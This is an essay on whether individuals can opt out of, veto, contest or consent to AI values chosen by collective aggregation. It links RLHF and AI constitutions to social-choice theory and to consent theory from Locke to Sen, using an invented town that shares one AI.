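# Individual opt-out rights and consent when AI values are set collectively

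## The decision and the ways a person could refuse it

Collective preference aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgments into one set of values or rules for an AI system. The procedure may be a vote, a statistical fit to people's ratings, a public deliberation, or a prediction of what people would want if they knew more. Under any of these procedures, some people will object to the result. Writers on the subject disagree about whether such a system should start from each person's own will, with groups forming when people ask for them, or from a collective will that individuals then live under. They also disagree about how far a person may refuse a result she did not choose.

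Objectors are easy to find. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzed PRISM, a dataset of people's stated preferences about chatbots. It found that nearly everyone supported truthfulness, but they had very different ideas of what it means. People disagreed openly about guardrails and how human a chatbot should seem.

### Where the pooling happens

Many chatbots get part of their character from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The standard method treats the people choosing as interchangeable and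 their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. But where people really do disagree, fitting one score to all of them is a form of preference aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and it works like an election with an unannounced voting rule.

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, picks C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, picks A by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, which compares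 the options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, picks B. Only six voters put C first, but four put it last, compared with eleven for A. The rule therefore determines who has a grievance and how many people do. Halpern and colleagues show that standard RLHF, given unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer, ranks answers as the Borda count would. That favours answers that most people can tolerate over answers that some love and others hate.

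An AI constitution is a written statement of how a model should behave. In the original technique, Constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers to fit a principle from the document. Training also uses a model's judgments, instead of people's, about which of two answers fits better. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, introduced a longer document, which the company treats as the final authority on its Claude models' behaviour. Claude uses that document to produce training material and to rank possible answers. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the text. Some other exercises have let members of the public propose principles or vote on them, but combining those votes raises the aggregation problem again, this time in choosing the principles.

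The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Yudkowsky's (2004) paper of the same name. A very powerful AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought more and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his extrapolated volition is for box B.

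People could also pool their views on matters other than a model's values. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) goes through the stages of building an AI system and identifies a collective decision at nearly all of them, starting with whether the system should be built for a given use at all.

### A town with one AI

An invented case helps distinguish the possibilities. A town of 100 people shares one AI and must decide how it should speak to each resident, when it should report a resident's conduct to others, such as neighbours or the police, and whether it may run the town's power grid with no human operator on watch. The town pools everyone's wishes on all three questions, and one resident, Ruth, dislikes every result.

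### Five things Ruth might ask for

She could withhold her data by giving no ratings, keeping her conversations out of training, and not answering the town's survey. This gives her some privacy, though perhaps less than she expects. Gârbacea (2026) warns in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a system can infer political views, health and finances from harmless-looking preferences about style. She would also still be using an AI shaped by her neighbours' answers, but with no influence from her own. Under some voting rules, though, a voter can get a better outcome by not voting. Bachmann and colleagues propose testing AI systems for this fault, since stating your preferences should never leave you worse off.

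Exit, or opting out, frees the refuser from the collective result and leaves it in place for everyone else. It can apply to decisions about data as well as values. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies that would decide on data collection for a whole group, acknowledges that this may erode individual choice, and suggests exploring a right to opt out of the assembly's decision. Exit requires an alternative to the system being left. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman observed that someone who dislikes her community's schools or zoning can move to another community, and that this possibility acts as a check even if few people move. He thought she has few alternatives if she objects to what her national government does. The AI equivalent of moving might be a group pooling its resources to build its own system, a case that Conitzer and colleagues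 discuss. A person could also opt out of individual treatment and return to the collective result. Gârbacea, who wants models to learn each person's preferences separately, includes a right to opt out of personalisation, and a user who exercised it would presumably go back to the common model.

A veto would let Ruth block an option for all 100 residents, including the 99 others who may want it. That is a great deal of power over other people, and it favours whatever arrangement continues when nothing passes. Refusals can also be counted together. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how individuals' consent can determine which options a society rules out, leaving the choice among the rest for later. A refusal may also be conditional. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of people who would accept a system that filters job applications only if its makers can show that its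 bias is low enough. Ruth might likewise refuse to let the AI run the grid unattended until it has run it under supervision for two winters.

A protected sphere is a set of matters that one person decides alone, whatever others prefer. Ruth does not need to object within her sphere, because the town has no right to decide those matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea when it asks the model to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks unwise, the model can voice its concern but should try to fix the bug the user's way. The document also asks the model to give weight to the interests of third parties, which limits any such sphere. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even giving just two people one protected matter each can conflict with what everyone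 prefers.

Finally, Ruth could contest a result and ask the town to reopen it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as backward-looking because it aims to change a past decision, whereas a veto applies before the option takes effect. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and looks for ways to get a different one. A rejected borrower uses recourse if she pays off old debts to qualify, and contests the decision if she shows that the bank had her income wrong. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone.

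A right of this kind needs procedures to support it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for an easy way to file a challenge, a review with some independence from the original decision, remedies that fix the problem, and a public register of appeals and the rule changes they lead to. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) classifies the outcomes of challenges, which range from reversing a decision for one person to repairing or withdrawing a whole system or changing a policy. Some challenges lead only to a public statement.

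Freiesleben and colleagues consider only decisions that are wrong by the decision maker's own standards. Ruth may also want to contest decisions that follow those standards. If the AI reports her for a bonfire she never lit, she can dispute the fact. But if she did light it and thinks the AI shouldn't report bonfires, she has to contest the rule, which also covers the other 99 residents.

### Separable and shared decisions

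How useful each refusal is to Ruth depends on the kind of decision. In a separable decision, each person can have a different answer without affecting the others. Friedman's example is the colour of a tie. Each man picks his own, even if the majority likes a different colour. A shared decision must have one answer for everyone it affects. His example is national defence, since he cannot have the amount he wants while his neighbour has a different amount. They can argue and vote, but afterwards both must conform.

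Many decisions fall between these two. Friedman calls them cases of "neighborhood effects", such as when a man pollutes a stream and forces the people downstream to exchange good water for bad. Each landowner could in principle decide for himself how to use the stream, but other people would bear some of the harm. Personal AI agents raise the same problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that aligning an agent with one person's goals leaves out the harm it does to third parties.

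In the town, the manner of speech can be set separately for each person, reporting affects third parties, and everyone shares the grid. The refusals therefore work roughly as follows.

| What Ruth does | How the AI speaks to her | When it reports residents | Whether it runs the grid unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds her data | The AI falls back on what suits her neighbours | The rule covers her all the same | One voice fewer, same grid |
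| Exits | Works, at little cost to the other 99 | Frees her, at the expense of anyone a report would have warned | Possible only if she leaves the grid or the town |
| Vetoes | Bans a style that others may like | Ends reporting for all 100 | Keeps an operator on watch for all 100 |
| Claims a protected sphere | Fits well | Fits only conduct that affects nobody else | No part of the decision is hers alone |
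| Contests | Changes her own settings | Can overturn a false report or reopen the rule | Can reopen the decision, perhaps after a blackout |

Exit and the protected sphere work well for speech but fail for the grid. A veto is far more than Ruth needs for speech, but for the grid it is the only refusal in the table that is sure to keep the operator at his desk. That is also why the other 99 might hesitate to give her one. Conitzer and colleagues make a similar contrast. Diners who disagree badly about a restaurant can split up and eat in different places, but a federal government that wants one system for all its citizens can hardly adopt two without splitting the country. They add that separate AIs, unlike separate dinners, may have to interact and could come into conflict.

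The boundary between the columns moves with technology and cost. Friedman observed that a long-distance turnpike with few entrances can charge each driver separately, while tollbooths at every entrance to an ordinary road would cost too much. The boundary has moved in a similar way for chatbots' style of speaking. In an example from Gârbacea, 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and training on the average gives everyone a direct model. In the town, that would leave 40 residents with a style they dislike, even though nobody needed a common answer on style. Developers can now avoid this fairly cheaply by adding a small set of adjustments for each user to a common model. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such sets from a single graphics processor.

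Even speech may not be perfectly separable, though. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) warns that systems tuned to each user's satisfaction can wear away shared knowledge and increase polarisation, even when every user is content. If the AI tells each of the 100 residents what she likes to hear about the mayor, the next town meeting will probably go worse for all of them. Gârbacea accepts this risk and varies how much can be personalised by type of behaviour. Tone, length and format can follow the individual. Answers on value-laden topics can too, but with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties stay the same for everyone.

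Somebody has to draw those lines, and Gârbacea would leave that to open deliberation and to processes that people can contest. Drawing them is then also a shared decision, so Ruth can choose her own tone of voice but not which matters count as private.

### What could bind her anyway

Suppose the town hears Ruth out and goes ahead with the unattended grid. Political philosophers give different reasons why she might still have to accept it. Libertarians ask whether she herself agreed, though Friedman, who calls unanimity the ideal, accepts majority rule as an expedient. Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule. If nobody could, they hold that it binds Ruth whether or not she agreed to it. Democratic theorists argue that the procedure gave Ruth the same say as everyone else, and that letting her refusal settle the matter would give her more.

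## Consent and unanimity, from Locke to the economists of 1990

The simplest reason to give Ruth is that she agreed. John Locke developed this answer in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can come under another person's political power without consenting to it. A government therefore has to begin with individuals who all agree to form a community. People who don't want to join can stay out, and they lose nothing because they keep the freedom they already had. Once the community exists, the majority decides for all its members.

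Locke dropped unanimity at the second step partly for practical reasons. Illness and business keep people away from the assembly, and those who attend have different opinions and interests, so getting everyone's consent to anything is "next to impossible". A society that needed it would not outlast the day it was founded. He also argued that a community is one body and can move only one way, so it has to go where "the greater force" carries it. And if decisions bound a member only when she consented to them, she would be as free as before she joined, and her agreement to join would mean nothing. The founders could require more than a majority, but they had to say so expressly.

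Almost nobody alive took part in founding their government, though. Locke accepted that parents cannot consent for their children, who are subjects of no government until they come of age and choose one. He therefore needed a way for people to consent without a ceremony. Express consent, in which someone openly promises allegiance, makes her a permanent member. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, and Locke inferred it from owning land, taking a lodging for a week, or even travelling on the highway. Someone who consents tacitly must obey the laws while she enjoys the land or the lodging, but she does not become a member. If she gives it up, she may join another commonwealth or help to start one on empty land. Robert Nozick later built a theory around this freedom.

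### The passenger who wakes up at sea

David Hume (1748), in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that remaining in a country shows consent only if a person thinks he has a choice in the matter. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, and Hume thought it absurd to infer a choice from someone who denies having made one. Nor can a poor peasant or artisan really leave if he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, whose staying there is no evidence that he accepts the captain's rule, because he could refuse it only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

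Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have, but complained that it hardly ever occurs. Even in the English revolution of 1688, which its admirers described as government by consent, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million. The truest tacit consent he could find was that of a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws.

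The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), asked when silence counts as consent. He described a meeting at which the chairman announces a plan and invites objections. Staying silent can commit the people in the room if they know that the chairman is asking for their consent and have a definite period in which to object. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not seriously harm them. Living in a country does not meet these conditions for most residents, because nobody asks for their consent and they can object only by emigrating. Simmons concluded that few people have consented to their state, expressly or tacitly. The obvious exceptions are naturalised citizens who swear an oath. Simmons was looking for actual consent, whereas the contractualists asked what people *would* agree to under suitable conditions.

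### Does using an AI count as agreeing with it?

A developer could apply Locke's argument to a chatbot and say that people who dislike its values can stop using it, so those who keep using it have accepted them.

Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, compares consumer technology with research on human subjects. Researchers have to tell participants the purpose of a study, its risks and what will happen to their data, and participants can nearly always withdraw later. Most internet users, by contrast, accept terms they have not read. They can switch off some settings, but companies can fill the gaps with data from other apps. For example, someone who hides her location from a social network still gives it to a rideshare service. Users can also give up their smartphones, but then they lose touch with their community. Kane calls these false choices but thinks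 people can still push back in smaller ways, such as holding phone-free gatherings or organising against self-driving cars, as drivers in California are doing.

Kane's argument about data also applies to values, where the developer's position is probably weaker. A person can use a chatbot for months without learning how it weighs frankness against tact, and it is hard to accept terms one has never seen. Simmons's conditions aren't met either, since nobody asked the user and there was no period for objections. How hard it is to stop varies a lot. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to a competitor in a minute, but an employee whose firm requires a particular system can't, and neither can Ruth, whose town has only one.

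Even Locke's generous version of tacit consent does not give the developer all the consent he needs. A lodger who stays for a week must obey the local laws during her stay, but staying does not mean she approves of them, and Locke denied that it makes her a member of the society. Using a chatbot might likewise oblige someone to follow the service's rules while she uses it, but it would not show that she shares its values. Nor would it show that people who never use the system consent to it, such as a man whom the town's AI reports to the police.

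The developer's best case is a user comparable to Hume's foreigner, who reads the constitutions that several companies publish, compares the chatbots and picks one. Her consent is about as real as tacit consent gets, but it covers only the version she read about, so the developer would need to ask again after changing it.

### Losing the vote

Suppose instead that Ruth joined the town willingly, knew how it made decisions, and then lost the vote on the power grid. In the chapter on voting in *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed with Locke that only the founding agreement needs unanimity. People who refuse it remain outside as "foreigners among citizens", but they do not block it. He then asked how a citizen can be free under a law she voted against.

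Rousseau answered that the assembly asks citizens whether a proposal fits the general will, not whether they like it. The general will is the will they share as citizens, and it aims at the common good. Each vote is an opinion on whether the proposal fits, and the count settles the question. In his view, a citizen who is outvoted was mistaken about the general will. Because that will is also her own, winning would have made her less free.

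This argument is reasonable when there is a fact to find. Suppose 101 people judge independently whether a bridge will hold, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, so a dissenter has good reason to doubt herself. But if each person's chance is 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. Rousseau admitted a condition of this kind when he said the argument presupposes that the majority still has the qualities of the general will.

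The argument that the majority is probably right fails altogether when people simply want different things. If Ruth dislikes the AI's chummy tone and her 99 neighbours enjoy it, their enjoyment doesn't show that she is wrong. Standard training on people's ratings has the same weakness, because it treats disagreement as noise.

Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), thought that no form of majority rule could keep outvoted citizens free. He defined authority as the right to command and autonomy as a duty to make the final decision about one's own actions. An autonomous person may still do as he is told, but he cannot regard an order as his duty merely because of who gave it. On a sinking ship he follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would be dangerous, and he would follow a passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else did. Wolff argued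 that only a unanimous direct democracy could have authority over autonomous people. Everyone votes on every law and a single "no" defeats it, so each law that passes comes from every citizen's own will.

Wolff acknowledged that unanimous direct democracy could rarely work, because any serious disagreement brings it to a halt. He thought it might last for a while among people who share an all-absorbing ideal, as in some nineteenth-century utopian communities and Israeli kibbutzim, or among self-interested people who all gain more by cooperating than by leaving.

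Locke's remedy was a promise to accept the majority's decisions. Wolff agreed that such a promise creates an obligation, but said that people who make it give up their autonomy, and called the result "voluntary slavery". The promise doesn't favour majority rule in particular, since people could just as well promise to obey a minority, or a dictator chosen by lot every day. Locke also held that the majority's greater force carries the community along, but Wolff pointed out that minorities often have the greater force. If Locke meant moral force, he still had to explain why the losers should obey.

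One of Wolff's own examples makes his conclusion look too strong. A community unanimously adopts rules for arbitrating economic disputes, and a member later loses a case. Wolff says that she must obey the board, whatever it decides, and that she remains autonomous because its guiding principles are her own. It seems she could say the same of majority rule if she had voted for that too. The difference may be that the rules of arbitration limit what the board may do, while a majority can pass anything. But then a majority that could decide only certain matters could bind her without making her a slave. So could an AI that applied a constitution every resident had accepted.

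### When nobody can opt out

No town has got every resident to accept such a document. Public health officials often face the same problem. A doctor can ask each patient for consent, but a town's residents share one water supply, which either contains fluoride or doesn't. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when officials may treat a divided group as if it had consented. Strict libertarians would say never, but Grill assumes that officials sometimes may, and looks for a rule to combine many individual answers into one.

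Grill rejects deciding group consent by counting how many people agree. Suppose one part of a group hardly ever chooses some unhealthy pleasure and supports banning it for the good of the other part, who enjoy it and object to the ban. For Grill, it makes no difference whether the ban has a thousand such supporters or a million. Liberals care about this kind of consent because people should be free to restrict themselves, and these supporters are restricting somebody else. A rule for group consent therefore has to take into account people's reasons for agreeing.

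Counting only self-interested consent creates a new problem. Grill describes a local ban on gambling that affects 24 people. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two hardly gamble and support it to help the addicts, and two love gambling and object. If a group consents when at least 70% of its members accept the ban out of self-interest, this group consents, at 20 out of 24, or 83%. If five more well-meaning non-gamblers move in, the share falls to 69% and the group no longer consents, even though support for the ban has grown. If four more keen gamblers move in instead, the share is 71% and the group still consents, even though opposition has grown. Grill proposes comparing the self-interested supporters with the objectors, and either leaving out the altruists or giving them less weight.

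How much each person has at stake also matters. In one of Grill's cases, 81% of a group of Spartan warriors mildly favour a ban on loitering in a courtyard they don't use, while the other 19% could not endure their training without the courtyard. In Athens, 81% of the warriors desperately want a courtyard built and 19% slightly object. Grill thinks only the Athenian captain could fairly report that her warriors welcome the plan.

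If a rule that weighs stakes adds up everyone's net gains and losses, whether or not they consented, it becomes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis in which consent no longer has a direct role. Grill recognizes this, leaves the choice of rule open, and suggests that it may be more sensible to justify public health policy in some other way.

Anyone who trains an AI on votes or ratings has less information than Grill's captain, because a vote records what someone preferred but usually not why. If most of the town votes for an AI that refuses to discuss betting, no one can tell from the count whether the gamblers asked for help or their neighbours decided they needed it.

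### The price of a universal veto

A unanimity rule avoids these puzzles because Ruth can refuse, so nobody has to guess at her motives or measure her losses. Economists wanted to know what a group gives up by protecting its members this way.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only by approximate unanimity. If a project is worth more than it costs, he reasoned, some division of the taxes will leave everyone better off, and the project's supporters should be able to find that division. If they can't, the project is probably not worth the money. He did not require complete unanimity because one stubborn member could then block everyone else.

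James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a rule by weighing two sorts of cost. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that others take against her wishes, and they fall as the rule requires more people to agree, reaching zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and trouble of getting agreement. They rise with the number required, and the last few holdouts can add greatly to them because each knows that the others need her. The best rule has the lowest total. Without decision costs, a rational person would always choose unanimity, and Buchanan and Tullock regarded these costs as the only sound economic reason to accept less. They also compared the costs of collective decisions with those of leaving people to act privately, so she should ask whether the group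 needs to decide at all.

An invented example shows how the best rule changes. Suppose *k* of 100 voters must agree. The external cost is 100 − *k*, and the decision cost is *k*²/100.

| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if the external cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 6.25 | 81.25 | 156.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| 75 | 25 | 56.25 | 81.25 | 106.25 |
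| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Requiring one more vote reduces the external cost by 1 and adds about *k*/50 to the decision cost, so the total is lowest at *k* = 50. In practice the voters would want 51, because with 50 a motion and its opposite could both pass. If the external cost doubles, each extra vote reduces it by 2, and the best *k* rises to 100. Halving the decision cost would also raise it to 100. The same 100 people should therefore use different rules for different matters. Rousseau had already recommended something similar, with a vote closer to unanimity for graver questions and a smaller majority for more urgent ones. Ruth's town might settle the AI's holiday greetings by a simple majority and still want nearly everyone's agreement before the AI runs the grid unattended.

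The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1969 that a person also suffers when others block something she wants. He argued that majority rule suits her best if she minds this as much as having something imposed on her, and doesn't know which side she will be on in future votes. Suppose Ruth sits on a committee of five, and each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the rest. With a simple majority, the outcome goes against Ruth about 31% of the time. If four of the five must agree, it goes against her 37.5% of the time. Under unanimity the figure is about 47%, because nearly every proposal she supports fails, although none she opposes can pass.

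Rae's conclusion depends on an unwanted proposal passing being as bad as a wanted one being blocked. In the committee of five, a four-fifths rule becomes best for Ruth once she minds the first more than one and a half times as much as the second, and unanimity becomes best above four times. For many decisions about an AI, the ratio is probably close to one. It could be much higher for a proposal involving an unattended power grid, since the town can try again next year if the proposal fails but may not easily undo a disaster.

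A veto favours the existing arrangement, whether or not anyone agreed to it, so it can also work against Ruth. If the AI already runs the grid alone, a neighbour who likes it that way can use his veto to stop the town from bringing the operator back.

### Why bargaining doesn't rescue unanimity

A simpler problem with unanimity is that large groups are unlikely to reach it. If each person independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, all 100 residents of Ruth's town accept it about 37% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance is about one in 23,000. For a billion people to have even odds of agreeing, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below one in a billion. Real refusals are not independent, and the odds are better where people tend to object to the same things, but a single refusal still blocks the proposal. A proportional veto, which lets a group block a share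 of the options that matches its size, is meant to keep some of unanimity's protection without giving every individual a veto.

Wicksell would reply that people can bargain. Suppose the unattended grid saves 75 residents 1 unit of money each on their bills, and worries the other 25 enough that each would need 1 unit to make up for it. The 75 could each pay a third of a unit into a fund that gives each worried resident a full unit. The 25 would then break even, the 75 would still be ahead by two thirds of a unit each, and all 100 could vote yes.

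This works if everyone knows who the worriers are. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, when only each person knows what she would gain or lose. They proved that as the group grows, the probability that it agrees to a worthwhile proposal goes to zero. They also gave an example in which the proposal fails even though everybody knows it is worthwhile overall.

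Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why. People have an incentive to understate their gains and exaggerate their losses. In the town, a resident who secretly likes the plan could pose as a worrier. She would then collect a full unit from the fund and enjoy lower bills as well, instead of coming out ahead by two thirds of a unit. Her only reason not to lie is the risk that her lie will defeat the plan. That risk is serious in a group of five, but in a group of 10,000 one report hardly affects the result, so she has little reason to be honest. If enough residents lie, there is no money left for the real worriers, and they refuse.

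Lehrer and Neeman consider a case much like the town's, in which three quarters of the people gain 1 and a quarter lose 1. The larger the group, the more certain it is that the change would do good on balance. Yet they prove an upper limit on the chance of its passing, and in large groups this limit falls in proportion to the square root of the group's size. A group 100 times as large has a limit about a tenth as high. Meetings that took no time would not help, because the difficulty is getting people to be honest about their stakes. So Buchanan and Tullock's advice to choose unanimity if deciding becomes easy enough also requires that people be honest about their stakes, which easier communication cannot ensure.

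The theorem assumes that each person can refuse any result she expects to leave her worse off than the status quo, that compensation comes from within the group, and that people's gains and losses are statistically independent, so one person's report is no check on another's. Some of these assumptions are open to dispute. Lehrer and Neeman relax the independence assumption by allowing neighbours to have similar gains and losses, but they restrict the procedure to using the number of people who report each value, not who they are. They also show that the result fails if everybody is certain to have the same interest, because each report is then a check on all the others and penalties can keep people honest. People in a town that is arguing about its AI are hardly certain to share the same interest.

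A more serious limit, as *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) points out, is that Mailath and Postlewaite assume a total cost that rises in proportion to the number of people. In 2003 the economist Martin Hellwig found the opposite result for a fixed cost. A flood wall might cost the same whether 100 or 10,000 people live behind it, and with enough people small contributions will cover it. Xi and Xie design payment rules for costs that grow slowly with the number of people. Under these rules, each person always does best by being honest, and nobody ends up worse off. In large groups, the payments cover the expected cost and total welfare comes close to the best possible.

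In their model, though, nobody dislikes the flood wall, whereas some people do dislike an AI's values. The total loss that needs compensation therefore grows with the population, even if the software costs no more to run. This makes shared decisions about an AI's values look closer to Mailath and Postlewaite's case than to the flood wall. Decisions that each person can make separately avoid the problem, because people who want a blunter chatbot can have one without compensating anyone else.

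This difficulty also seems to arise in practice, as in American oil fields. Owners with wells on the same field do better if they run it as a single operation, and they generally agree on this. Yet Lehrer and Neeman cite research showing that in 1975, more than a century after petroleum was first discovered in America, as many as 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully under unified management. Private information is only one possible reason for the delay, but the case studies they cite find that reform is slower when more people are involved and their gains and losses are less certain.

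According to Lehrer and Neeman, a large group that bargains in this way either stays close to the status quo or overrides the rights of at least some members. They take this as a reason to rely on smaller groups and mention representative democracy as a possible example. Wolff, however, thought that a body such as a parliament could not bind the people it represents.

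## Private rights against unanimous preference, from Sen in 1970 to AI training

A group's unanimous preferences can conflict with each member's right to decide private matters. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule for combining preferences can always respect both, even if only two people have one private choice each.

Sen's examples of private choices were modest. If you prefer pink walls to white, he wrote, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would like your walls white. You should also be free to sleep on your back or your belly, however strongly a nosy majority feels about it.

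### Three conditions that conflict

The options in Sen's theorem are complete descriptions of society, down to the colour of everyone's walls. A rule takes each person's ranking of these options and produces a ranking for society. Sen did not ask much of society's ranking. It only had to be free of cycles, so that any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option in the set beats. He then set three conditions:

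- **Unrestricted preferences.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. A person is decisive over a pair if society must rank the two options as she does, whichever she prefers.

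Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always avoid a cycle. He meant the two options in a person's pair to differ only in something personal to her, such as her own walls. The proof doesn't use this restriction, but without it there would be little reason to call the condition liberal.

### One copy of a book

Sen illustrated the proof with two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude ranks "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last, because he would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd enjoys the idea of Prude having to read it and hates to see the book go to waste, so he ranks "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" last.

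1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, that is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, that is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society does too.

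"Prude reads" therefore beats "Lewd reads", which beats "nobody reads", which beats "Prude reads". Whichever option society chooses, it either overrides one man's private choice or picks something both men like less than one of the others.

The example does not depend on the two private choices sharing an option. Christian Geist (2009), in a lecture with the same title as Sen's paper, goes through every way two people's pairs can overlap. If both people are decisive over the same pair, any disagreement about it creates a conflict. In every other case, some set of rankings produces a cycle.

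Society could also choose without a consistent ranking. Geist points out that this works for two options at a time, but a society facing all three still has to pick one. If it may never pick an option when someone's right or a unanimous preference favours another available one, all three are ruled out.

### Two residents and their assistants

The same thing can happen with AI assistants, even when each person has her own. Suppose the town's AI has a companion mode, in which it chats like a close friend, and each resident can turn it on or off. Ruth thinks the mode is bad for people and worries most about her lonely neighbour Dan. Dan enjoys it, but most of all he wants Ruth to loosen up and try it. The rankings below follow a proof in Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. The last column gives Borda scores, with three points for a first place.

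| Who uses companion mode | Ruth's ranking | Dan's ranking | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1st | 4th | 3 |
| Only Ruth | 2nd | 2nd | 4 |
| Only Dan | 3rd | 3rd | 2 |
| Both | 4th | 1st | 3 |

Ruth prefers to have her own companion mode off whatever Dan does, and Dan prefers to have his on whatever Ruth does. If each controls one assistant, only Dan will use the mode, but both would prefer that only Ruth used it. Ruth's right means that "neither" ranks above "only Ruth", and Dan's right means that "only Dan" ranks above "neither". Since both prefer "only Ruth" to "only Dan", the three rankings form a cycle.

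The Borda count picks "only Ruth", which gives the companion to the person who doesn't want one and takes it away from the person who does. This matters because standard RLHF resembles the Borda count. Real raters compare answers rather than whole arrangements of people and assistants, so they would be unlikely to produce this exact result. But the Borda count always follows a unanimous preference and never lets one person decide anything alone, so it overrides any private right that conflicts with a unanimous preference.

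Developers can reduce a dissenter's influence further before training begins. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice between each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority as noise. If 99 residents prefer a chummy tone and Ruth doesn't, her view of how her own assistant should speak counts for one vote in a hundred when every rating is kept, and for nothing when only the majority's choice is.

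### Ignoring nosy preferences

Sen thought the problem was the Pareto principle. Prude and Lewd agree only because each has a nosy preference, meaning a preference about what happens in another person's protected sphere. They also agree for opposite reasons, since Prude wants to protect Lewd and Lewd wants to shock Prude. In *Rights* (1996), Sen returned to what "preference" and "unanimity" should mean in cases like this.

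In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau proposed a test for meddling that uses only people's rankings. Roughly, someone meddles if she opposes what her neighbour wants in the neighbour's private choice and ranks the two options in that choice further apart than the two in her own. Prude ranks "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last, so he seems to care more about Lewd's reading than about his own. Lewd meddles too. With two people and one private choice each, the paradox arises only if both meddle.

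Sen's own proposal, from 1976, separates the preferences a person has from those she wants society to count. In Suzumura's restatement, one first finds a ranking that fits everyone's preferences about their own private choices. In the book case, this puts "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last. A liberal, in Sen's sense, asks society to count only the parts of his own ranking that agree with this one. If Lewd is a liberal, he can still wish that Prude would read the book, but he doesn't ask society to act on the wish. The preferences that society counts are then no longer unanimous, and Lewd reads the book himself.

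One liberal is enough to prevent the conflict, however many people there are, provided that the private rights are consistent with each other. A liberal doesn't have to give up any claim over his own affairs. He also doesn't need to know what everyone else wants, because a well-informed umpire can work out which of his preferences to leave aside.

This means giving up the full Pareto principle, because society may now choose something that everyone likes less. Geist also worries that society can no longer decide from rankings alone if reasons matter, and that someone who looks nosy may have a legitimate concern, such as how Lewd will behave after reading the book. An AI developer would face the same problem with Ruth, whose objection to Dan's companion might come from prudishness or from having watched him stop seeing his friends.

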